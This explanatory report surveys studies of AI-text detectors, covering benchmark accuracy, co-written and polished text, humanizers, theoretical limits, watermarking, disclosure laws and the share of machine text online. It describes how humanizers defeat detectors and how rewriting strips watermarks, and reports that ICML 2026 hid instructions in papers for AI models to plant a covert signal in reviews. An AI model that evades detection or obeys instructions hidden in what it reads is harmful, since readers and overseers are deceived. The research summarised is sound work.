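In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector based on RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four models then wrote a counterpart to each. The table shows the results for the three commercial products, using a score of 0.5 out of 1 as the threshold for flagging text as machine-written.

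| Detector | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 text missed | Claude Sonnet 4 text missed | Claude Opus 4 text missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 37.3% | 2.7% |

Originality.ai looks poor here mainly because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for it. It nearly always gave a machine text a higher score than a human one, but many of its scores for machine text were below 0.5. The same score means different things on different detectors, so a fair comparison cannot use one threshold for all of them.

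Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that a school or company first decide what false-positive rate it can tolerate. It would then adjust each detector's threshold, using texts known to be human-written, until the detector stays within that limit, and compare how much machine-written text each detector misses.

With a limit of 1% on the share of human passages wrongly flagged, Pangram missed at most 0.3% of any model's text, GPTZero 2.9% and Originality.ai 13.7%. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram's figure hardly changed and Originality.ai's rose to 23%. GPTZero missed everything, because it had scored about 14 of the human passages near the top of its scale and could meet the limit only by flagging nothing. The researchers also tried a limit of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test that, because a single mistake is already 0.05%.

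GPTZero objects that the researchers read the wrong field of its output. It reran the benchmark with its 2026 version and reported 99.5% accuracy for itself and 99.1% for Pangram. These figures don't establish which is better for a school, because accuracy combines false accusations with misses, and GPTZero was testing its own product.

Short texts are harder to classify. For the next comparison, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to the value that best separated human from machine text in each genre. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the share of machine text missed, averaged over the four models.

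| Kind of text | Average words in human passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5%, 0.4% | 2.4%, 3.3% | 1.7%, 1.0% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0%, 0.4% | 0.5%, 2.4% | 0%, 0.7% |
| News | 460 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 1.0%, 0.8% | 0.3%, 0.4% |
| Novels | 967 | 0%, 0% | 0.5%, 1.0% | 0.3%, 0.2% |

On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts as machine-written, depending on the genre. It missed at most 7% of machine-written reviews and blogs, while GPTZero missed up to 20%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. The results for very short news items mean little, because the test seems to have included only nine from each source.

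This comparison makes all the detectors look more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors. The human passages also came from public collections that the companies might have used in training.

Epoch AI avoided the threshold problem by using the verdict each product normally gives. It tested the products' June 2026 versions on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. On 297 passages that newer models had written from simple prompts, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

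### Results on 36,427 documents

Desai and colleagues ran ten of their 72 models and Pangram 4.1 on a much larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. The table shows how five systems did on the 16,149 texts written entirely by machines and on 9,687 English texts that were reliably human-written.

| Detector | Machine-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
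| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram both detected about 97% of machine-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one human-written text, a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and Pangram flagged none, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram.

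Someone who asks a chatbot whether a text is machine-written may get a much less accurate answer, depending on the model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 identified only 56% of the fully machine-written texts. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged about 18% of a slightly larger set of human texts as machine-written.

The models may have seen some of these public datasets in training. To check, the researchers tested two of the models on 200 stories from after the models' training ended, and accuracy on prose fell by less than two percentage points. They also suspected that models were using dates as a clue, because Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a text's old date as evidence that a machine couldn't have written it. When they replaced every year mentioned in 190 documents with 2026, the best models' verdicts changed no more than when they ran the same test twice.

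Results on new journalism were less reassuring. Desai and colleagues took 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, after every model in that test had been released. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the researchers used Pangram's verdicts as the standard. Of the articles that Pangram considered human, Carbon flagged 0.5%, Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8% and Opus 5.5 flagged 3.4%. Some of the flagged articles may be machine-written ones that Pangram missed.

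Carbon also agreed with only 78% of Pangram's 188 flags, leaving about 41 articles on which the two detectors disagreed. Both catch about 97% of known machine text, so at least one of them was less reliable on new journalism than on the benchmarks. If 1% of articles are machine-written and a detector catches 97% of them, a false-positive rate of 0.01% means that about 99% of its flags are right, but a rate of 0.5% means that only 66% are.

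One of the paper's 12 authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which gave the researchers free use of its detector. Another works at Google DeepMind. Pangram's involvement is a reason to be careful about the news test, which treated Pangram's own classifications as correct. The main result, though, hardly favours the company, since cheaper general-purpose models did as well as its detector.

### The 2019 forecast

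OpenAI predicted in 2019 that larger models would be harder to detect. This proved correct for detectors that are not updated. OpenAI trained a RoBERTa detector on GPT-2's output and reported about 95% accuracy on the full GPT-2. When Jabarian and Imas tested a version of it on text from 2025 models, its AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the genre and model, and in many cases was near 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

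The forecast has so far been wrong for detectors that keep up with new models. Plain text from 2026 models is much better than GPT-2's, yet Pangram detects nearly all of it. One likely reason is that post-training gave chatbots a recognisable style instead of making their writing ever more human. The forecast also left out the possibility that better models would become better detectors.

OpenAI thought in 2019 that a practical detector might need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. The best detectors now meet that standard on human text in benchmarks, but they still miss about 3% of fully machine-written text. For most purposes, missing machine-written text is a less serious error than flagging human text as machine-written.

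### Distrust in schools and publishing

Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, calls false positives the biggest concern for a professor checking students' writing. Turnitin, which many universities use, has put its false-positive rate at 4% of sentences, according to Bloomberg. At that rate, an honest 50-sentence essay would contain two flagged sentences on average.

The false positive rate for whole documents is lower. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* quotes Turnitin's figure of 0.51% for academic writing. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 human-written papers a year would get about 500 false flags. Pangram claims its own detector would produce four. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after making a similar calculation.

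Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg test its service, and neither Jabarian and Imas nor Desai and colleagues included it in their studies. Independent evidence that other detectors have improved is therefore of little use in judging Turnitin, which checks many students' work.

Detectors also contradict one another. *The AI Detection False Economy* (Betts, 2026) describes an article written without AI that leading detectors scored at 100%, 78% and 42%. Wheeler mentions that GPTZero labelled the US Constitution as machine-written. A method based on perplexity could well make that mistake, because the Constitution appears so often in training data that a language model can predict nearly every word.

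These examples are good reasons to distrust particular products, but not detection in general. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* traces how opinion of detectors changed. A 2023 test of 14 tools, not including Pangram, found them "neither accurate nor reliable". Newer commercial tools do far better but remain divisive, partly because people now use them to publicly accuse prize-winning authors and newspaper columnists. In Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, Jabarian says the open-source tools "are not great at all" but thinks schools can use good detectors responsibly.

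Owen (2026), in *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*, quotes the essayist Brunella Tipismana Urbano as comparing people who deny that most machine text is detectable to people who deny that airplanes exist. The evidence supports Urbano's view for whole texts that nobody has disguised. But students and authors seldom get to choose which detector is used on their work, and they cannot inspect how a commercial detector reached its score. General-purpose models at least produce reasons that an accused writer can answer. Desai and colleagues found that explanations from different models mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less about which piece was decisive.

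A dispute in May 2026 shows how much the date of a test matters. Critics accused a writer of using AI for a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether a machine had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. Desai and colleagues think Granta was only "a few months early". In their sample, Claude Opus 4.7, released that April, judged the prose correctly in 84% of documents.

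## Why detection weakens on rewritten and jointly written text

The best software catches about 97% of texts written entirely by a machine, but detectors do worse when a chatbot has changed text that a user supplied. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data showing that nearly two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are for this kind of change. Some of the detectors' errors are technical, and others arise because the question of who wrote a text has no single answer when a person supplies the ideas and a model supplies the words.

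### Ideas from one author, words from another

Desai and colleagues dealt with this by asking about ideas and prose separately. They define ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order. Either part can come from a person or a machine, which gives four kinds of document. The table shows how often leading models correctly identified who wrote the prose in the sample of 860 documents.

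| Ideas | Prose | Documents | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 229 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Machine | Human | 50 | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Machine | Machine | 287 | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| Human | Machine | 294 | 81.2% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% |

Detection accuracy is about 77 to 81% when a person had the ideas and a model wrote or rewrote the prose, and at least 95% in the other cases. On the full collection, which has 8,539 documents of this kind, the best detectors scored 81 to 83%.

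Much of the drop in detection performance comes from the definition of machine prose. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as machine prose, however little the model changed. In the lightest version of one dataset, the model altered a median of 2% of the words. A detector that labels such a document "human" is scored as wrong, although most people would probably agree with the label.

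Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only after the editing passes a threshold, which it estimates by comparing short sequences of words. Because the two definitions disagree about lightly edited text, the researchers did not score Pangram on this kind of document. Pangram averages 97.5% on the three easier cases, and Fable 5.2 averages 98.8% on the same three. Across all four cases, Fable 5.2 averages 94.4%.

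The leading models were often better at working out who had the ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas behind machine prose 99% of the time. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 was right about the source of the ideas in 98% of the stories, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. In one story about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a machine because of the stock choices and the stated moral, and the prose to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". There were only 50 of these stories, all from one dataset, so the results may not apply to essays or news.

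Opus 5.5 sometimes treated old dates as a sign of human writing, which also caused mistakes here. When it used this argument on texts that expressed human ideas in machine prose, its accuracy in judging who or what wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. The date showed when someone wrote the original, but a model could have rewritten it years later.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), an essay on working with language models, points out that software might find the machine-written passages but cannot infer who built the argument and checked it, which a teacher or editor also wants to know. A writer may reject five of a chatbot's suggestions, rework the sixth and then ask the chatbot to criticise the result, leaving little trace of that process in the finished text.

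### How much machine text is enough?

For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that logged every change, sometimes alone and sometimes with one of five models. In the resulting 362 texts, an average of 51% of the tokens came from a model, and authorship switched between person and machine about 23 times per text.

Anyone who wants a single label for such a document has to choose a cut-off, τ. The label is "machine" if

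machine-written tokens / all tokens ≥ τ

Suppose a model wrote 120 of the 400 tokens in an essay, a share of 0.3. The essay counts as machine-written if the threshold τ is 0.1, but as human-written if τ is 0.5. A detector that flags the essay is therefore right under the first threshold and wrong under the second.

Many collections used for testing detectors leave τ unstated. Dycke and colleagues varied τ between 0.1 and 0.5 and measured the effect on a detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught. For one simple detector, the score changed by 0.07 on their own texts and by as much as 0.8 on another collection.

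University rules often depend on what the model did as well as how much it wrote. The researchers therefore tried several definitions, two of them based on such rules, on the same logged texts. The table shows the results for two commercial detectors.

| What counts as machine-written | GPTZero, F1 | Pangram, F1 | GPTZero, false positives | Pangram, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document in which a model wrote at least half the tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 11.5% | 15.5% |
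| A sentence in which a model wrote at least half the tokens | 0.87 | 0.85 | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| A machine-written sentence that answers the question or contains a key idea | 0.45 | 0.44 | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| A machine-written sentence that came from a request for more than polishing | 0.26 | 0.25 | 54.3% | 60.1% |

The researchers counted the label "mixed" as a machine verdict, so the false-positive rates do not mean that Pangram flags 15.5% of purely human essays. If a model wrote 30% of a document and Pangram called it mixed, the label was accurate but still counted as a false positive. The low scores in the last two rows are a more fundamental problem, because the detectors saw only the finished wording and not what the writer had asked the model to do.

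Software that labels smaller pieces of text would help with part of this problem. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) proposes judging individual tokens, since people and models can alternate within a sentence. An editor could use those labels to decide which passages to check for invented facts, but they would not show whether the argument came from a person or a model.

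### When a model polishes a person's work

Scientific conferences have run into this problem with peer reviews, the reports in which experts assess submitted papers. Several conferences let reviewers use a model to improve their wording but not to write the review. To test whether software could enforce such a rule, Saha and colleagues had models polish 3,499 reviews written before 2018 and write new reviews of the same papers.

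On the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram applied the label "AI" to at least 97% of the reviews written without human input. It also applied that label to 3.1% of the polished human reviews, while GPTZero did so for 3.4%. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had polished all of them this way, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

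A complete ban on AI would also be hard to enforce, because a detector can miss AI-polished text. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "human", so it would have missed most of the violations. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of the same reviews "human" and most of the rest "mixed".

Reviewers may also break the rule without meaning to. Models sometimes added new criticisms when asked only to polish a review, especially if they were given the paper, a generous word limit and no instruction to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI", and over 90% of those in which a model had expanded a reviewer's main points to about four times their length. Pangram Labs had announced that machines wrote 21% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, but Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes many jointly written reviews.

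Open detectors err in the opposite direction, missing most human text that a model has rewritten. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 human texts and had four small open models produce matching versions of each. They set every detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on the human originals. RADAR, in the last row, is a detector trained to resist paraphrasing.

| Detector | Machine text caught | Machine text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by a model |
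|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | not given | 12.2% |

Having a model rewrite its own text made only a modest difference, so rewriting does not always prevent detection. A rewritten human text probably keeps many of the person's choices of detail and order, which a detector based on predictability rates as unpredictable. Perrone and Romano caution that the amount of rewriting also contributed to the gap.

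Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that generated and edited text also differ in style. Across eight models and five kinds of writing, generated text consistently had higher entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and more varied vocabulary than human text. Edited text had slightly more varied vocabulary than its human source but lower entropy, and the clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density, the share of words that carry content. A detector trained on text that models wrote from scratch may therefore rely on the wrong signs when applied to edited text.

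### Abstracts in four disciplines

The results that Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* look worse than those for polished peer reviews. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They then had Gemini 3 Flash improve each abstract or write a new one from the article.

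| Text | Period | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstract | 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstract improved by a model | 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Abstract improved by a model | 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstract written by a model | 2013–15 | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| New abstract written by a model | 2023–25 | 97.3% | 85.1% |

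Karr and colleagues treat the improved abstracts as honest editing and conclude that honest writers risk punishment. This goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows, because the prompt told the model to rewrite the prose, make at least some changes and make it sound more human. A student who asks for grammar corrections would probably get a lighter edit. Saha and colleagues told their models to preserve the content and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. They also counted only the label "AI" as a flag, whereas Karr and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.5. The flagging rate for "polished" text can be 3% or 80%, depending on how heavily the model edits and what counts as a flag.

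The recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which of their authors used a model. Pangram flagged 26.6% of those in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Theologians may use chatbots more, or their ordinary prose may look more like a chatbot's. Among all the texts from 2023 to 2025, those with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, and those with more numbers tended to get lower ones. But that comparison includes the machine rewrites, so it cannot show that scholarly vocabulary gets authors flagged when they didn't use a model.

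### What humanizers do to detectors

A humanizer rewrites machine text so that it appears human-written. Russell and colleagues ran detection software on the articles they had shown to experienced readers and found that the effect of humanizing varies greatly between detectors. In one batch, o1-pro had tried to avoid the habits those readers listed in their guidebook. The table gives true-positive rates, each based on 30 machine-written articles.

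| Detector | Ordinary o1-pro articles | Humanized o1-pro articles |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| GPTZero | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90.0% |

Binoculars caught two of the 30 humanized articles and Pangram caught 27, while the five readers, by majority vote, caught all 30. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT depend on how predictable each token is, which rewriting can easily change. Trained detectors can learn from examples of rewritten text. A version of Pangram intended for humanized text caught 29, but it flagged three of the 30 human articles, compared with two for the ordinary version.

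Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram could still detect machine-written text after a commercial humanizer had rewritten it, while GPTZero and Originality.ai became less reliable. They expected the contest between detectors and humanizers to continue and recommended regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

Two later experiments used a different commercial humanizer and got very different results. Saha and colleagues ran it on fully machine-written reviews. Afterwards, the three open detectors they tested caught none of the reviews, although Fast-DetectGPT had caught all of them before. Pangram's "AI" labels fell from 100% to 44.6%, but it labelled another 48.2% "mixed", so it still flagged 92.8% of the reviews as at least partly machine-written. GPTZero labelled 86.7% of the humanized reviews "AI".

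After Karr and colleagues ran their abstracts through the same product, Pangram and GPTZero flagged only 1.5 to 4% of the machine rewrites. Abstracts are shorter than reviews, and a cut-off of 0.5 may miss texts that Pangram would call "mixed". The humanizer's version and settings may also have differed. Neither experiment isolates the cause, and each used just one humanizer, so they don't establish how often humanizers in general defeat the best detectors.

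Humanizing can also make a cautious reviewer who wrote an honest review much more likely to face an accusation. GPTZero labelled 3% of the polished human reviews "AI" before humanizing and 65.6% afterwards.

The tests provide less evidence about the quality of the rewritten text. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanizer had preserved the scientific meaning, although it lengthened the average text from 180 words to 229. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) describes monthly leaderboards that compare 11 to 14 humanizers by how often they evade detection and how similar their output is to the original. Similarity is a weak check on accuracy because a text with one wrong date or a missing "not" can still be very similar to the original.

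The same paper tested five detectors on texts from US federal agencies and on rewrites by current models. Only one separated the originals from the rewrites with an AUC above 0.8. The other four were Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and a classifier from the GPT-2 era, so the result provides no evidence about commercial detectors.

### Are people starting to write like chatbots?

Detection would also become harder if human writing became more like machine writing. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reports an analysis by Fırat Mıhcı of 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics they rose from 0.9 to 1.3, which could be chance.

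Mıhcı argues that this creates a dilemma for developers. A detector trained on older human writing may flag authors who have picked up the new vocabulary, while one trained on recent papers may learn to accept machine wording as human. This is plausible, but the reported evidence is only word counts, with no test of whether any detector's accuracy changed. The counts also cannot show whether authors wrote "nuanced" because they had seen it so often or pasted it from a chatbot. Mıhcı founded a company that sells a humanizer, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

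*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* gives a reason to expect human and machine writing to be similar in science, even if nobody imitates a chatbot. Researchers revise their drafts to meet the strict conventions of their journals and disciplines. A model can follow the same conventions because it learned from papers that follow them. This would make a scientific abstract harder to classify than a personal essay.

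Unedited machine text can still be distinguished from human writing, despite their growing similarity. In 2026, Shan and colleagues found consistent differences between human and generated writing, and Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch. Individual words are becoming weaker evidence faster than the overall pattern of the writing is.

### A limit on every possible detector

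In theory, sufficiently similar writing would defeat any detector. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is another name for AUC, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TV is the total variation distance between human and machine writing, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The formula follows from the fact that a detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, whatever threshold it uses. Plotting the highest possible true-positive rate against the false-positive rate gives a line that starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the right-hand side of the formula.

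If TV is 0.2, the limit is

0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68

and if TV is 0.9, it is

0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995

Avoiding false accusations requires a low false-positive rate, which limits how much machine text a detector can catch. The share it catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 91% of machine text when the TV is 0.9, and at most 21% when it is 0.2.

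Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better models could imitate human writing more closely and so reduce the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, calls their theorem an impossibility result, although it implies that detection is nearly impossible only when TV is close to 0.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this was too pessimistic, because a detector may have more than one sample. If all the samples come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between sets of human and machine samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless TV is 0 for a single sample.

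Suppose human and machine posts differ only in how often they contain a certain feature, which appears in 60% of machine posts and 40% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and the best guess about a single post is right 60% of the time. An investigator who has 101 independent posts from one source can classify the source as a machine if more than half of them contain the feature, and will be right about 98% of the time. The TV between sets of 101 posts is about 0.96, which raises the limit on AUROC from 0.68 to 0.999.

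Having several samples from one source helps a platform investigating a network of accounts more than it helps a teacher with one essay. A long document can supply several samples if the same author wrote all of it. In 2026 one section of the NeurIPS conference rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, largely because the detector Pangram had flagged a high share of the passages in each. Suppose Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished passages, and a paper has 20 such passages. If the errors were independent, the chance that Pangram would flag at least half of them would be less than one in a billion. Saha and colleagues make this argument in general terms, but they warn that an author's style could cause the same error repeatedly. Joint authorship also weakens the argument, because the samples no longer come from one source.

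*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), another survey, presents the two results together, and they are compatible. Neither establishes how large the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is for any actual model, or whether it is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues did not prove that chatbots will learn to imitate human writing perfectly, nor did Chakraborty and colleagues prove that any existing detector can find the differences that remain.

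TV is at least a detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so test results give a minimum for it. In the large test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 96.7% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the reliably human ones. TV for those collections was therefore about 0.97 or more, apart from sampling error, though some of the difference may come from how people assembled the collections. But when a detector catches only 4% of humanized abstracts, the result doesn't show whether TV is small or a better detector would catch most of them.

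### Watermarks

A developer can deliberately add a detectable difference to machine-written text instead of searching for accidental ones. In a well-known method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software selects a new set of favoured tokens before the model picks each token. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to select the set in a way that looks random, then slightly raises the scores of the tokens in it. Several tokens usually fit, so a reader is unlikely to notice the change.

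Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the favoured tokens. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, g the number that were favoured and γ the share of the vocabulary that is favoured each time. An unmarked text should contain about γT favoured tokens by chance. The test measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary favoured, chance would give about 100. If the count is 130,

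z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than two in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach such a score, a rate the holder of the key can calculate in advance without collecting examples of human writing. Someone who writes in simple English should also be no more likely than a novelist to be falsely flagged, because the favoured tokens are unrelated to style.

A watermark increases the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit on detector performance can be close to 1 for a watermarked model. Watermarking works best when the model has several plausible words to choose from, and post-training tends to narrow that choice. When one token is almost certain, a slight preference for certain tokens cannot change much.

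Rewriting weakens the mark because it replaces tokens without regard to the key. Suppose it leaves the pattern intact in half of the 200-token text and reduces the other half to chance. The expected count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls from 4.2 to 2.1, a score that about 2% of unmarked texts would reach. A text four times as long with the same proportion of favoured tokens would bring z back to 4.2. If a rewriter removes the pattern completely, a longer text won't make the mark detectable.

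Watermarking also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which is why Perrone and Romano left it out of their tests. Companies that offer a model as a service can mark everything it writes, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the decoding software and can leave the watermark out. The absence of a watermark therefore does not show that a person wrote the text. A company can also keep a record of its model's output and search it for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. Paraphrasing defeats this method less easily, but it too covers only models whose providers take part.

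The ICML 2026 conference found a way to mark machine-written reviews without the model provider's help. It placed hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, for any AI model reading them to include a covert signal in its review. The organisers could then test for the signal with a known error rate. Unlike a watermark in the model, this works only if the reviewer gives the model the file and the model follows the instructions.

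### Legal duties to mark text

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, so older products may have had longer to comply.

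The law does not require providers to mark jointly written text when their system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. A spelling correction clearly qualifies, but a chatbot's thorough rewrite of someone's draft might not. Providers therefore have to distinguish polishing from writing, much the same task that is difficult for detectors, although providers can see the user's request and the original text.

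The Act places a separate duty on people and organisations that use these systems. If they publish machine-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest, they must disclose its origin. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish a machine-written report without a label if an editor has checked it and the paper takes responsibility for it.

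Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content with a visible notice to users and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The metadata is lost when someone copies the words into a new document. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

The EU's marking duty covers openly licensed systems, but a provider cannot stop someone who has downloaded the weights from removing the marking step. A propagandist who runs a model privately has a strong motive to remove it.

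## Whether generated misinformation appeared at the scale predicted

Early warnings about language models included three testable predictions: misleading text would become cheap to produce, malicious actors would use models to produce it, and it would mislead more people than before. The price has certainly fallen, to a few cents at most for a whole article, but that doesn't show that anyone took advantage of it.

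### How much of the web machines write

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The measured share of AI-generated text is much lower, though estimates vary widely. All the estimates come from running detectors over pages saved in a web archive.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled English pages for the Pew Research Center. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrects for the detectors' known errors. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at newly published English websites. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, counted new English articles and lists.

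| Source | Texts counted | Share written or edited by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | up to 35% |
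| Graphite | New English articles and lists, early 2025 to early 2026 | about 50%, counting only mainly machine-written ones |

The age of the pages explains much of the spread in the estimates, because a page from 2015 is very unlikely to contain chatbot text. It doesn't explain why one estimate for pages of any age is 10% and another is 24%. Both teams drew on the same archive and used the same small open version of Pangram, although the second team added another detector for English pages. Language doesn't explain the difference either, because the second team found more machine text on English pages than on others.

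The correction for errors accounts for at least part of it. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, a detector will flag

p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which gives a rough false-positive rate. For a true share of 24% to produce only 10% of flags, the true-positive rate would have to be about 39%:

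0.24 × 0.385 + 0.76 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

The detector would then be missing three-fifths of the machine-written pages. That seems like a lot, even if many of them were human pages that a model had lightly edited, so the teams probably also differed in how much editing made a page count as machine-written. Both figures are far below 90%.

The trend also depends on what one counts. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite classed 35.9% of new articles as mainly machine-written within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and that the share has stayed around half since early 2025. *The uneven rise* finds that the machine-written share of all pages has sped up, rising by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since then. Both results can be right because old pages stay online. If half of new material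 is machine-written, it keeps raising the share of all pages, which is now a quarter. Graphite also left out pages that are neither articles nor lists, such as a shop's home page.

Much of the growth in machine text is on obscure sites. *The uneven rise* sorts websites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. In the least connected tier, 27.5% of pages contained machine text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected. The two lowest tiers accounted for about 79% of the increase since the end of 2021. Sites in these tiers include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, which are not the kind of sites people had in mind when they warned of propaganda in 2019.

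### Machine-written text and false text

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had become less accurate as machine text spread. For each of 33 months, they had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five checkable claims from each site in a sample, and 50 online workers searched for evidence for or against the claims. The share of claims the workers refuted did not rise with the share of machine text. The correlation was −0.19, which could easily be chance.

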